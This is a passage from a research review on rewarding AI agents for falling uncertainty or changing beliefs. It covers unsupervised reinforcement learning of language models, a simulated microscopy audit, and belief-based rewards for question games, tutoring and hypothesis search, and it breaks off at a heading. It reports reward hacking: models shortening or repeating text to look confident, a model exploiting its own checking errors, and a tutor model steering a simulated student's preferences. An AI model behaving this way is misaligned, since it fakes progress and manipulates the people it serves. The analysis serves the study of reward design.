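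The experiment tested only one task, using models with at most about 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Later results with images were more encouraging, with EPIG working reliably with pretrained networks in the follow-up by Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth. Active learning can therefore still be useful when it starts from a pretrained model, although this may not hold for language reward models.

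### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

In the examples so far, the agent chooses the data and a separate rule updates the model. If reinforcement learning changes the model directly, the model can earn a reward for confidence by becoming more confident without new evidence.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn to solve problems without access to the correct answers. In one version of the training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one. Other versions reward the model for having low entropy or for assigning high probability to its own output.

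Let $p$ be the probability of the most common answer. Training also includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the previous version of the model. If each round of training reached the best trade-off between the two, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a probability of 0.60 would rise to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the probability rises the same way whether the most common answer is right or wrong. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the expected change in a model's confidence is zero.

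Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that $p$ still converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same and every round makes at least a minimum amount of progress. They call this sharpening, since training strengthens the model's existing preferences. The proof treats each problem separately, but in a real network, training on one problem also affects the answers to others.

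In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the most common answer improved accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems at least as much as rewarding correct answers did. With further training, the reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy fell. They tried five confidence-based rewards and varied four training settings. Nearly all the combinations eventually got worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

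The model's writing also changed in ways that raised the reward without improving the answers. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short solutions. If each word has a probability of 0.9, five words together have a probability of 0.59 and twenty words only 0.12. Rewards for low entropy often led to repetition, since predictable words at the end lower the average entropy.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy-based reward. On 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right on two of the other three problems and from right to wrong on one.

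### When sharpening helps

Sharpening improves accuracy when the model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 on 80% of the problems and 0.2 on the rest, where some wrong answer is more common. A single attempt is right 52% of the time. If training makes the most common answer certain on every problem, accuracy rises to 80%. Before training, the model could have reached the same accuracy by generating many answers and choosing the most common one, so the benefit of training is that it now needs only one attempt.

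If the right answer instead has a probability of 0.4 on every problem and a single wrong answer has 0.6, sharpening reduces accuracy from 40% to zero. Rewarding belief in a known correct answer would not have this effect, because confidence in a wrong answer would lower the reward.

The amount of training data also matters. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. With the largest set, the model saw each problem only about once, so the collapse cannot have come from repeating problems too often. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems while mostly preserving its general behaviour. As evidence, the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

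Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on a separate set of competition problems, even though the model's most common answers to the 32 were almost all wrong. Learning those answers can't explain the improvement, so sharpening must also have changed something more general, such as how consistently the model carries out its reasoning.

These results favour test-time training, in which a model adapts to the particular questions it has to answer. When He and colleagues trained and tested a model on the same 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then levelled off without collapsing. Accuracy also improved on a different set of problems.

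For longer training, they recommend a reward that depends on an external check. They tested a partial version on arithmetic puzzles in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so the model checked its own and earned reward for those it judged correct. The accuracy of these judgements dropped around step 200, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own checking mistakes, and then recovered. The model solved more puzzles than it did with an entropy-based reward. An ordinary program could check these solutions without the model's mistakes, but many problems have no such simple test.

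## What did a direct test in automated microscopy find?

In the microscope study, Kalinin used the complete recordings to compare the uncertainty reward with the change in true error after every spectrum.

### What the agent could buy

Roccapriore, Kalinin and Ziatdinov used the same recordings in *Physics discovery in nanoplasmonic systems via autonomous experiments* (2021). They show nanoparticles of indium oxide with added fluorine and tin. The electron beam loses energy by setting off collective oscillations of the particles' electrons, and the amount lost depends on the particles' shape and arrangement. Roccapriore and colleagues found that the signal was generally strongest when the beam passed near a particle but not through it, so an image of the surroundings helps to predict the spectrum. Their program had the complete image from the start and chose only where to take the next spectrum,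 whereas Kalinin's agent also has to use resources to acquire its images.

The field measures 33 by 63 pixels, and 1,963 of its 2,079 locations have a recorded spectrum. Kalinin kept 300 of these for testing and 120 for calibration, which left 1,543 for the agent to choose from. A spectrum costs 0.30 units of time. An image with a side of $L$ pixels and a relative scan time $\tau$ costs $(L/17)\tau$ units, and scanning faster blurs it over a width of

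$$\sigma(\tau)=\sqrt{\frac{1/\tau-1}{0.12}}$$

pixels. A 17-pixel image at full scan time costs 1 unit and has no added blur, while the fastest scan costs 0.2 units and has a blur of 5.8 pixels. There are eight window sizes and six scan times, so the agent has 48 ways to take an image, plus the option of a spectrum.

Setup uses 52.6 of the 150 units: 5 for a coarse overview, 32 for the panel of reference images, and 15.6 for twelve starting pairs of an image and a spectrum. The controller decides how to use the other 97.4. Its actor picks the next operation, and its critic estimates future reward. When an image raises the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to take such images again, even though they bring no immediate reward. Predictive variance determines the locations, so the reward trains only the choice between imaging and spectroscopy and the choice of imaging settings.

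### The reasons behind the reward

The reward is the fall in average predictive variance over the 32 reference images, multiplied by a weight that grows with the number of spectra. Each part prevents a particular distortion.

Keeping the panel fixed prevents the average variance from falling just because the panel's members change. Suppose the reward instead used the average over locations not yet measured, and four remained, with variances of 4, 1, 1 and 1. Measuring the first would remove it from the average, which would fall from 1.75 to 1 even if the model had learned nothing about the other three. The panel images also stay at the same quality, because switching to sharper ones could lower the variance without any new spectra. The scale that converts variance into reward is set from the twelve starting spectra and then stays fixed. If the program kept re-estimating it, a few very strong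 responses would stretch the scale and make the uncertainty look smaller.

The panel uses about a fifth of the agent's budget, but the agent never receives the spectra at those 32 locations. Kalinin decided against a validation set partly to save spectroscopy time, but the saving is small here. The images use more of the budget, and measuring the 32 spectra would add only 9.6 units. The agent could then estimate its actual error, with a relative standard error of about 25% if the errors were normally distributed. The risk of overfitting is a better reason than saving time to leave the spectra out.

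Keeping the negative rewards lets random errors from refitting the model largely cancel out. Time is a hard limit, not part of the reward, so the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh it against uncertainty.

Kalinin calls the weight maturity. Before the campaigns, he trained each model on between 12 and 1,543 spectra and fitted a curve to its error:

$$E(N)=E_\infty+(E_0-E_\infty)\frac{N_0}{N+N_0}.$$

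$E_0$ is the error of always predicting the average response, and $E_\infty$ is the error the curve approaches with unlimited data. The weight $N/(N+N_0)$ is the share of the possible improvement that the model has made after $N$ spectra, so it reaches one half at $N_0$. At the average settings the controllers chose, an image and a spectrum together use about 0.8 units, so there is room for roughly 130 spectra by the end, including the first twelve.

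| Model | $N_0$ | Weight after 12 spectra | Weight after 130 spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 31 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Dropout network | 26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Deep kernel model | 97 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

For the deep kernel model, the weight is still rising quickly when the campaign ends. Rewards with a rising weight do not telescope, which creates an incentive to delay useful measurements, so this incentive lasts for the whole campaign. The weight also does not measure whether the model's uncertainty is right. The dropout network matures fastest but approaches the highest error of the three. Kalinin fitted the curves to data from the same specimen, so a designer working with a new material would have to assume that they still apply.

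### Rewarded steps and real errors

For each spectrum, Kalinin compared the fall in panel uncertainty with the fall in mean squared error on the 300 test locations, then calculated the rank correlation between the two within each campaign. The correlation would be 1 if larger falls in uncertainty always came with larger falls in error, and −1 if the order were exactly reversed. The table gives the average correlations for the controllers trained on the uncertainty reward.

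| Model | Rank correlation | Steps with lower uncertainty that raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.009 | about 50% |
| Dropout network | −0.527 | about 70% |
| Deep kernel model | 0.037 | about 48% |

With the random forest and the deep kernel model, a rewarded step was about as likely to raise the error as to lower it. With the dropout network, the reward tended to be higher when the predictions got worse. Multiplying the reward by the maturity weight barely changed the correlations (they became −0.013, −0.536 and 0.038), as expected, because the weight is positive and changes little from one spectrum to the next.

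Kalinin does not settle on a cause. The dropout network may have had too little training. Each refit makes 16 passes through the data in batches of 64, so a network trained on 64 spectra or fewer gets only 16 updates. A barely trained network predicts nearly the same value everywhere, and switching off some of its units makes little difference. With more data and more updates, its predictions would spread out, which could both lower the error and raise the dropout variance. That would produce a negative correlation, but nobody has tested this explanation.

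Kalinin also checked the uncertainty at the end of each campaign. If a model is calibrated and its errors are normally distributed, about 95% of the true responses should lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction.

| Model | Responses within the interval | Rank correlation of stated uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.8% | 0.228 |
| Dropout network | 46.3% | −0.104 |
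| Deep kernel model | 72.9% | 0.192 |

All three models were overconfident. The dropout network's coverage is consistent with normally distributed errors about three times as large as the model predicts. The deep kernel model's coverage excludes measurement noise, and including the model's own noise estimate raises it to 88.4%.

The random forest's intervals had fairly good coverage, yet its reward had almost no relation to its progress. Both can be true because coverage depends on how large the uncertainty is, while the reward depends on how it changes from one spectrum to the next. The last column of the table is slightly more encouraging, since the random forest and the deep kernel model tended to make larger errors where they were less certain. Their uncertainty may therefore have been of some use for choosing locations, even though its step-by-step changes were a poor measure of learning.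 Kalinin also cautions that a weak correlation over single steps does not rule out a benefit over a whole campaign.

### The same audit with different imaging costs

The costs and the blur are assumptions, so Kalinin changed them and trained new controllers. In the second version, an image's cost depends only on the scan time, but larger windows are blurrier because the beam has to scan a larger area in the same time. A 33-pixel image at full scan time costs 1 unit instead of 1.94 and has a blur of 4.8 pixels instead of none.

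| Model | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, changed | Uncertainty fell but error rose, original | Uncertainty fell but error rose, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.009 | −0.087 | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| Dropout network | −0.527 | −0.497 | 70.2% | 70.6% |
| Deep kernel model | 0.037 | 0.024 | 48.0% | 46.7% |

The final errors changed by less than 1 unit on average, and every 95% interval for the change included zero. The mismatch between reward and error therefore doesn't depend on one particular price list. But both versions used the same specimen, three models and starting spectra, so the repeat provides little evidence about other materials or better uncertainty estimates.

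### Did the reward produce a better model?

A reward that gives the agent little information about each step could still lead to a good policy, so the final errors matter more. Kalinin compared the learned controllers with three controls. The first ranks locations by uncertainty in the same way but chooses operations and settings largely at random. The second also chooses locations at random. The third alternates between a 17-pixel image at full scan time and a spectrum, ranking locations by uncertainty. The table shows the final root-mean-square error, averaged over six sets of starting spectra with two trained controllers per set.

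| Model | Learned controller | Uncertain locations, random settings | Random locations | Fixed alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 33.96 | 33.74 | 34.51 | 32.90 |
| Dropout network | 36.55 | 36.17 | 35.71 | 35.90 |
| Deep kernel model | 37.97 | 40.90 | 43.07 | 33.59 |

With the deep kernel model, the learned controller clearly beat random locations, by 5.1 units. With the dropout network, it did slightly worse than random locations. These comparisons overstate the reward's effect, because the reward did not determine which locations were measured. With the deep kernel model, the first control, which ranks locations by uncertainty without any reward, accounts for about 2.2 of the 5.1 units, and the controller adds the other 2.9. With the other two models, the learned controllers did 0.2 and 0.4 units worse than the first control, which is well within the variation between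 starting sets.

Even the 2.9 units are uncertain, because the deep kernel results had a standard deviation of 2.4 across only six starting sets. The controllers also showed little sign of having learned which images to take. Their average window was about 16 pixels and their average scan time about 0.55, almost exactly the averages over all the available settings. A controller could match these averages and still be selective about its images, but each had only twelve training campaigns.

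Fixed alternation had the lowest error with the random forest and the deep kernel model, and it beat the learned controller with all three models. However, the error in the table was measured on clean 17-pixel images, the same kind that the alternating control collects, while the learned controllers' models were trained on images of mixed sizes and amounts of blur. The alternating control collected only about 86 spectra in the time available, compared with roughly 130 for the learned controllers, so the match between training and test images probably helped more than the extra data. This comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a fixed schedule from the effect of that match.

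The result still counts against the learned controllers if the designer wants predictions from clean 17-pixel images. The 32 reference images were also of this kind, and the controller was free to take such images every time. It did not find the better policy available to it. The training was at fault if the alternating policy would also have earned more reward, whereas the reward was misaligned with the goal if that policy would have earned less.

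### Sampling where the model expects to be wrong

An agent can also choose where to measure by estimating the model's error directly. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration to Optimize Structure-Property Learning in Microscopy*, Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues (2025) trained one network to predict a whole spectrum from an image and a second to predict the first one's error. The program took the next spectrum where the predicted error was highest, with a bonus early on for images unlike those already measured. Because the errors shrank quickly as the first network learned, the second network predicted each error relative to the current average.

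On recordings from a different kind of microscope, the program started with 30 spectra and chose 170 more. Over 100 trials, it reached a lower overall error than random sampling. Adding dropout uncertainty to the score reduced the ten largest errors but not the overall error. Dropout can therefore help somewhat in choosing locations, at least with a different network and material.

The second network learns from errors on spectra that the first has already trained on, so it may underestimate errors elsewhere. Vatsavai and colleagues found that the method could get stuck when the first spectra did not represent the specimen well, so they spread out the starting locations to reduce this risk. They also warn that a region containing only noise would keep a high error however often the agent sampled it, which is an example of the noisy-television problem. Their suggested remedies include avoiding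 similar images once the error stops falling.

### Accuracy and discovery favour different models

Kalinin trained a second set of controllers to find the strongest response. They measure where the predicted response is highest, and they earn a reward each time they find a response stronger than any they have measured before. This reward needs no maturity weight, because it is based on measured responses and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The strongest response in the recordings is 255.0.

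| Model | Aim | Final error | Best response found | Runs that found the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Strong response | 35.17 | 250.27 | 2 of 12 |
| Random forest | Lower uncertainty | 33.96 | 234.77 | 0 of 12 |
| Dropout network | Strong response | 40.32 | 247.97 | 0 of 12 |
| Dropout network | Lower uncertainty | 36.55 | 249.74 | 3 of 12 |
| Deep kernel model | Strong response | 45.52 | 251.45 | 5 of 12 |
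| Deep kernel model | Lower uncertainty | 37.97 | 252.84 | 8 of 12 |

Among the learned controllers, the random forest gave the most accurate predictions, while the deep kernel model found the maximum most often. Part of the reason is that the random forest learns faster. When trained on all 1,543 candidates, with images that suit each model, the deep kernel model has the lowest error, at 11.9, compared with 14.2 for the random forest and 18.7 for the dropout network. But the deep kernel model needs about three times as many spectra as the random forest to make half of its improvement, and a campaign ends long before it becomes as accurate.

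An agent can find the strongest response without predicting accurately everywhere, because the error is an average over 300 locations and finding the maximum takes only one visit to the right one. Searching for uncertainty sends the agent to unusual structures, one of which may have the strongest response. In a deep kernel campaign that Kalinin shows, the agent looking for strong responses concentrated on one promising area, while the agent looking for uncertainty also visited an isolated feature on the other side of the specimen. With the dropout network, an agent that always followed the highest prediction reached the same best result, 247.97, from every set of starting spectra, probably because it settled on one good area and stayed there.

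The learned controller contributed little to the deep kernel model's discoveries. A control that ranked locations by uncertainty and picked its settings at random found the maximum in 4 of 6 runs, the same proportion as the learned controller's 8 of 12.

### When the instrument drifts

In the first campaign, an image and its spectrum always came from exactly the same place, which may not be true on a real microscope. *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment* (2024) notes that imperfect scanning can shift the actual measurement point away from the intended one, and that the resulting errors are difficult to detect.

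Kalinin first measured how much position errors matter by giving trained models images from slightly displaced locations. A shift of 5 pixels nearly doubled the random forest's error in predicting the response, from 0.276 to 0.526 on a normalised scale. He then ran a separate campaign of 300 time units in which the position drifted. The agent could take an image, take a spectrum, or recalibrate by matching its latest image to a reference. Recalibrating took 1 time unit, and the agent then had to take a new image before the next spectrum. The table shows average results when the aim was to find a strong response.

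| Controller | Position error, in pixels | Spectra | Best response found | Error in predicted spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast images, no recalibration | 7.20 | 152 | 246.50 | 0.714 |
| Recalibration at regular intervals | 1.29 | 75 | 241.81 | 0.695 |
| Regular recalibration with a model of the drift | 1.14 | 75 | 241.54 | 0.695 |
| Learned | 3.46 | 115 | 244.85 | 0.693 |

Regular recalibration reduced the position error by more than 80% but halved the number of spectra. The predictions improved by less than 3%, and the best response found was lower. A model of the drift gave a still more precise position but made no visible difference to the predictions. The learned controller recalibrated about ten times per campaign. Its results for position and discovery were between those of the two approaches, and its prediction error was about the same as with regular recalibration.

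Drift adds another way for an uncertainty reward to fail. When the aim was to learn the relationship between images and spectra, the agent was again rewarded for the weighted fall in the random forest's variance. That reward has no term for position. If a spectrum comes from the wrong place, the program still adds it to the training data, and the trees' predictions can converge on a false relationship. Controllers trained on this reward recalibrated 4.7 times per campaign on average, less than half as often as those trained to find a strong response. Kalinin reports that here too, lower uncertainty did not necessarily come with lower error. The drift was simulated, and the more detailed drift model had an advantage because its list of possible motions included the periodic one in the simulation.

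### One specimen, recorded in advance

All of these results come from one small specimen. The training and test locations lie next to each other, and the 17-pixel windows around two neighbouring locations share about 94% of their pixels. The errors therefore measure how well a model fills in gaps within this specimen, and they could be much larger on another one. Repeating a campaign with different starting spectra shows how much the results vary by chance, but not how much they would vary between specimens.

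The simulation also leaves out several things that would affect a real campaign. Refitting a model uses none of the time budget, and the beam never damages the specimen. The agent can't measure the same location twice, and the simulation adds no noise to the recorded spectra. The study therefore cannot show whether the reward would attract an agent to noise or lead it to split one long measurement into several short ones to earn more reward.

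Finally, the audit covers only the steps that the agents took. Kalinin did not test how every alternative operation at each step would have changed the reward and the error. The correlations show that rewarded steps were usually no better than chance at lowering the error, or worse, but they don't show whether the reward would have ranked the available actions correctly.

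## What happens when language models are rewarded for changes of belief?

A program can query a language model about its beliefs, so several research groups have used changes in those beliefs as a reward. In some of their systems, the program that calculates the reward has the right answer, while in others nobody knows it.

### Belief in the right word

In Twenty Questions, a player tries to identify a secret word by asking at most 20 yes-or-no questions. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained two small language models to play it with a method they call ΔBelief-RL. After each reply, the program uses a short prompt to read off the probability $b_t$ that the model assigns to the secret word. The change in belief is

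$$\Delta\mathrm{Belief}_t=\log b_t-\log b_{t-1}.$$

If a reply raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04, the change is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t=r_{\text{end}}+\lambda\max(\Delta\mathrm{Belief}_t,0)+r_{\text{pen}},$$

where $r_{\text{end}}$ is the reward for winning the game, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the belief reward, and $r_{\text{pen}}$ contains penalties for long games, repeated questions and invalid ones.

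Apart from the clipping at zero, the belief reward has the same form as ALINE's training reward, and calculating either one requires the right answer. In Twenty Questions, the program that runs the game has the secret word. An agent exploring an unfamiliar specimen has no source for the right answer, so it cannot calculate this reward.

Auzina and colleagues checked the belief measure before training on it. First, the models read games that a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had played. Their belief in the secret word rose during the games, and rose faster in those DeepSeek won. Second, the models played games in which the program drew eight possible questions at each turn, simulated the reply to each, and kept the question that raised the belief most. This clearly increased the success rate for all three model sizes tested. The method isn't a practical way to play, because choosing the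 question requires knowing the secret word.

The main experiment started with models already trained on 8,918 example turns. The table shows how often they found the word in games with 433 new words.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| ΔBelief-RL | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Another table in the paper gives 35.65% for the larger model. Either figure is more than twice DeepSeek-V3.2's 14.35%. On tasks they had not trained on, the trained models also did better than those trained with the standard method. In a murder mystery with five suspects, for example, the larger model led by 28.5 percentage points.

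The belief reward may not explain the whole improvement. The standard method gives every turn in a game the same credit, while ΔBelief-RL credits each turn separately, so a penalty for a repeated question falls on the turn in which it was asked. The smaller model's success rate was also 8 points higher than with standard training, although its belief in the secret word grew no faster during games.

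The trained models still waste questions. In one game, the larger model learned that the secret was an apple, a pear or an orange. It then asked about bananas, grapes, peaches, pineapples and cherries before it found the answer, "honeycrisp".

The model's questions also tend to list examples, such as "apple, banana, orange, or grape". Mentioning related words might raise the probability of the secret word whatever the reply, which would earn reward without providing information. The reported tests don't separate this effect from real learning, although the higher success rates show that many of the questions were useful.

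### Falls in belief and the weight of the reward

If every reply is truthful and the model updates correctly, the probability of the secret word never falls, because each reply can only rule out other words. A fall therefore means that the model or the simulated answerer made a mistake. The measured changes range from about −22 to 24, and a change of −22 means the probability fell by a factor of more than three billion.

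Clipping removes the penalty for such falls. When Auzina and colleagues kept the negative values, training went noticeably worse, because large negative rewards could outweigh the reward for winning. But clipping also lets a model earn reward for recovering from its own mistakes.

The incentive to move the belief back and forth is weaker here than in the earlier examples. Each turn receives credit for its own change in belief and for the result of the game, but not for later changes in belief. A question that lowers the belief therefore earns no credit when the belief recovers.

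A weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 gave the best results, while training collapsed at 0.5 and above. Winning a game is worth 2 points, whereas the largest rise in belief would earn 2.4 points in a single turn at a weight of 0.1 and 12 points at 0.5. The collapse may have happened because the models were exploiting the belief reward, or simply because such large rewards made training unstable.

### Lucky guesses

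A reward that uses the right answer also depends on luck. Suppose eight words remain, all equally likely. A question that divides them into two groups of four always doubles the probability of the secret word, and so earns 0.69. Guessing a single word earns 2.08 if the guess is right and 0.13 if it is wrong, or 0.38 on average. The dividing question is better on average, but a lucky guess earns three times as much, so training has to average over many games to identify the better choice.

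Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, avoid this problem by using simulated tasks where a program can calculate the exact posterior. They score an agent's action by comparing it with the choices of a planner that acts on that posterior. In one task, an agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. After it has lifted two cups without finding the cylinder, there is a probability of one half that it is under each of the other two. Naming one of them then scores about −7.4, whether or not the guess is right, while lifting another cup scores 0.

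With this reward, accuracy improved by an average of 17.1% across three models and three sets of tasks. The agents had learned to keep looking for longer, and the share of episodes in which they answered with enough evidence rose from 8% to 51% on one set, from 0.4% to 12% on another and from 36% to 74% on the third. But each step added about as much evidence as before training, and given the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate.

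This reward does not depend on the agent's own statement of its beliefs, so the agent cannot earn more by claiming to be certain. But calculating it requires a simulator that can list every possible answer and specify how each one relates to the evidence. That is feasible for four cups but much harder for an open-ended scientific question.

### Finding out how a student learns

The uncertainty can also be about the person in the conversation. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a method that later work calls CURIO to train a language model to teach simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. After every exchange, a separate model with fixed parameters reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each type of student. The teacher receives one reward based on these estimates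 and another for the general quality of the lesson.

Let $p_t(u)$ be the estimated probability of type $u$ after $t$ exchanges, and let $u^*$ be the student's true type. Wan and colleagues compared several rewards:

| Reward | Formula for one exchange | Requires the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*)-p_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
| Rise in log accuracy | $\log p_{t+1}(u^*)-\log p_t(u^*)$ | Yes |
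| Accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*)-\tfrac12$ | Yes |
| Information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t+1}\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | No |
| Certainty | $\log 2+\sum_u p_{t+1}(u)\log p_{t+1}(u)$ | No |

The first two rewards telescope, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel when they are summed over a conversation, leaving only the difference between the final and initial values. Wan and colleagues cite the theorem that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't strictly apply here because their formulas omit the discount factor and the conversations end. A teacher therefore still gains from a better final estimate of the student's type. That suits their purpose, since the reward for general quality ignores the student's type.

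Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared each teacher's conversations with those of a teacher trained only for general quality. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with the extra reward. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

| Reward | Adapts better to students who like stories | Adapts better to students who like hands-on activities | Better conversation in general |
|---|---|---|---|
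| Rise in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
| Rise in log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Information gain | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Certainty | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

Rewarding the rise in log accuracy gave the best compromise, as the teacher adapted better to both types and its conversations were slightly better. When rewarded for the rise in accuracy, the teacher learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn.

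Two of the rewards led to exploitation. If the estimate becomes certain and correct after the first exchange, the reward for the rise in accuracy totals 0.5, while the accuracy reward gives 0.5 for every exchange, or 5 over ten. Teachers trained on accuracy did prolong their conversations, fewer of which ended within the turn limit. Wan and colleagues say that this also hurt conversation quality. But rewarding the rise in accuracy gives no incentive to prolong a conversation, and teachers trained on that reward did just as badly against the baseline on general quality, so length can't be the whole explanation.

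The certainty reward caused a more serious problem, which Wan and colleagues call controlling behaviour. The reward does not depend on whether the estimate is right, and the teacher can influence the estimate through what it says. In one conversation, the student says that it loves stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and suggests experiments. The student then says that it learns best by doing things. The teacher can therefore make the estimate more certain by changing the evidence rather than by understanding the student.

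Teachers trained on certainty almost always lost the comparison for students who liked stories. Yet they scored highest for general conversation quality, because the judge there did not consider whether the lesson suited the student. A designer who looked only at general quality would have chosen the certainty reward, even though it produced teachers that suited only half of the students.

Information gain also doesn't use the true type, but it didn't fail in this way. On average over the two types, it beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons for adaptation, the same share as the reward based on the rise in log accuracy. But its conversations were the worst in general quality. All these results come from simulated students of only two types, and real people might resist a teacher's suggestions more or express their preferences less clearly.

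### Searching for surprising hypotheses

In open-ended research, there is no known right answer to base a reward on. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. A group of language models proposes a hypothesis, writes a program to test it on the data, runs the program and interprets the output. The search favours follow-up hypotheses in areas that have already produced surprises, but occasionally tries neglected areas.

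To measure a surprise, the system asks a language model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, then asks another $n$ times with the test results in the prompt. If the model answers "true" $k_0$ times before the test and $k_1$ times after it, its beliefs are

$$\text{before: }\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0,\;1+n-k_0),\qquad \text{after: }\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\;1+2n-k_0-k_1).$$

A surprise occurs when the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5. The search receives a reward of 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise. The next table shows three cases with $n=30$, the value used with GPT-4o.

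| "True" before | "True" after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 24 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.55 | No |
| 16 | 13 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes |

The belief moves by 0.23 in the second case and 0.05 in the third, but only the third counts as a surprise. The formula also weights the two sets of answers equally, so a study of 50 people can shift the belief as much as a study of 50,000 unless the model's answers reflect the difference in sample size.

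Agarwal and colleagues combine the answers in this way because the model doesn't reliably combine old beliefs with new evidence. GPT-4o's initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After the model read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its belief fell to 0.51. If the two sides were equally strong, they should have cancelled out and left the belief near 0.96. The formula would give about 0.74, which is closer but still a large change for evidence that favours neither side.

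Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses tested on each, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search strategies. This shows that the search was good at earning its reward, but not whether the surprises were discoveries, because chance alone can produce some of them. If 500 tests were run at the usual 5% significance level for effects that don't exist, about 25 would still give a significant result.

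### What people thought of the surprises

Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets on a scale from 0 to 1, with three people rating each hypothesis. The hypotheses came from searches with four different rewards. One reward was based on changes in the language model's beliefs, and the other three were based on how often the model said "yes" when asked directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

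| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

About two thirds of the hypotheses chosen because they shifted the model's beliefs also surprised people, with a 95% interval of 63% to 71%. That share was at least three times as high as for any other reward, so measuring a change in belief predicted what would surprise people much better than asking the model for its opinion.

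The raters had a master's degree or a doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, but not necessarily in the subject of the dataset. They typically spent about 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Raters who knew the subject well gave a similar result, 0.62, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the high figure. The overall 0.67 is higher than the separate figures for raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject, so Agarwal and colleagues presumably calculated it differently.

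The ratings for interest and usefulness are almost the same for all four rewards, so the findings that shifted the model's belief were no more useful to people than the others. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search, but it could also mean that surprise has little to do with usefulness. They acknowledge that surprising a language model is only a proxy for finding something new to people.

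### Surprises that earlier findings explain

The original system judged every hypothesis against the model's initial beliefs, even after hundreds of tests. If it found that income predicts saving in one group of people, it could earn the same reward for finding the same pattern in a similar group, although the second result was no longer surprising. Agents that plan with an unchanged model can also be rewarded several times for one discovery.

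Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, tested how often this happened. They showed experts in neuroscience and social science 50 hypotheses per field, each with the results of the five most similar earlier ones. Among the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had classed as surprising, the experts judged that earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 in neuroscience (29.54%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%).

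With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 18 to 44% and 13 to 42%. An earlier finding can also be informative without making a new result obvious, so some of the 21 may still have been worth testing. The paper's appendix for the details of the study contains only "TBA".

The follow-up replaced the model's initial belief with one that takes earlier findings into account. Before each test, the program puts the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results into the prompt. The model then rates the new hypothesis on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the program converts the rating to a number from 0 to 1. The program now counts a surprise when the model's belief after the test differs from this earlier belief by at least 0.3.

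In runs of 200 hypotheses, the new measure reduced the number of surprises from about 85 to 53. Agarwal and colleagues describe this net drop of about 37.5% as spurious surprises. The measure removed 53.5% of the original surprises and added others, equal to 16% of the original number, in cases where earlier findings had pointed the wrong way. About a quarter of the final surprises were therefore new.

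### Changing the reward or changing the search

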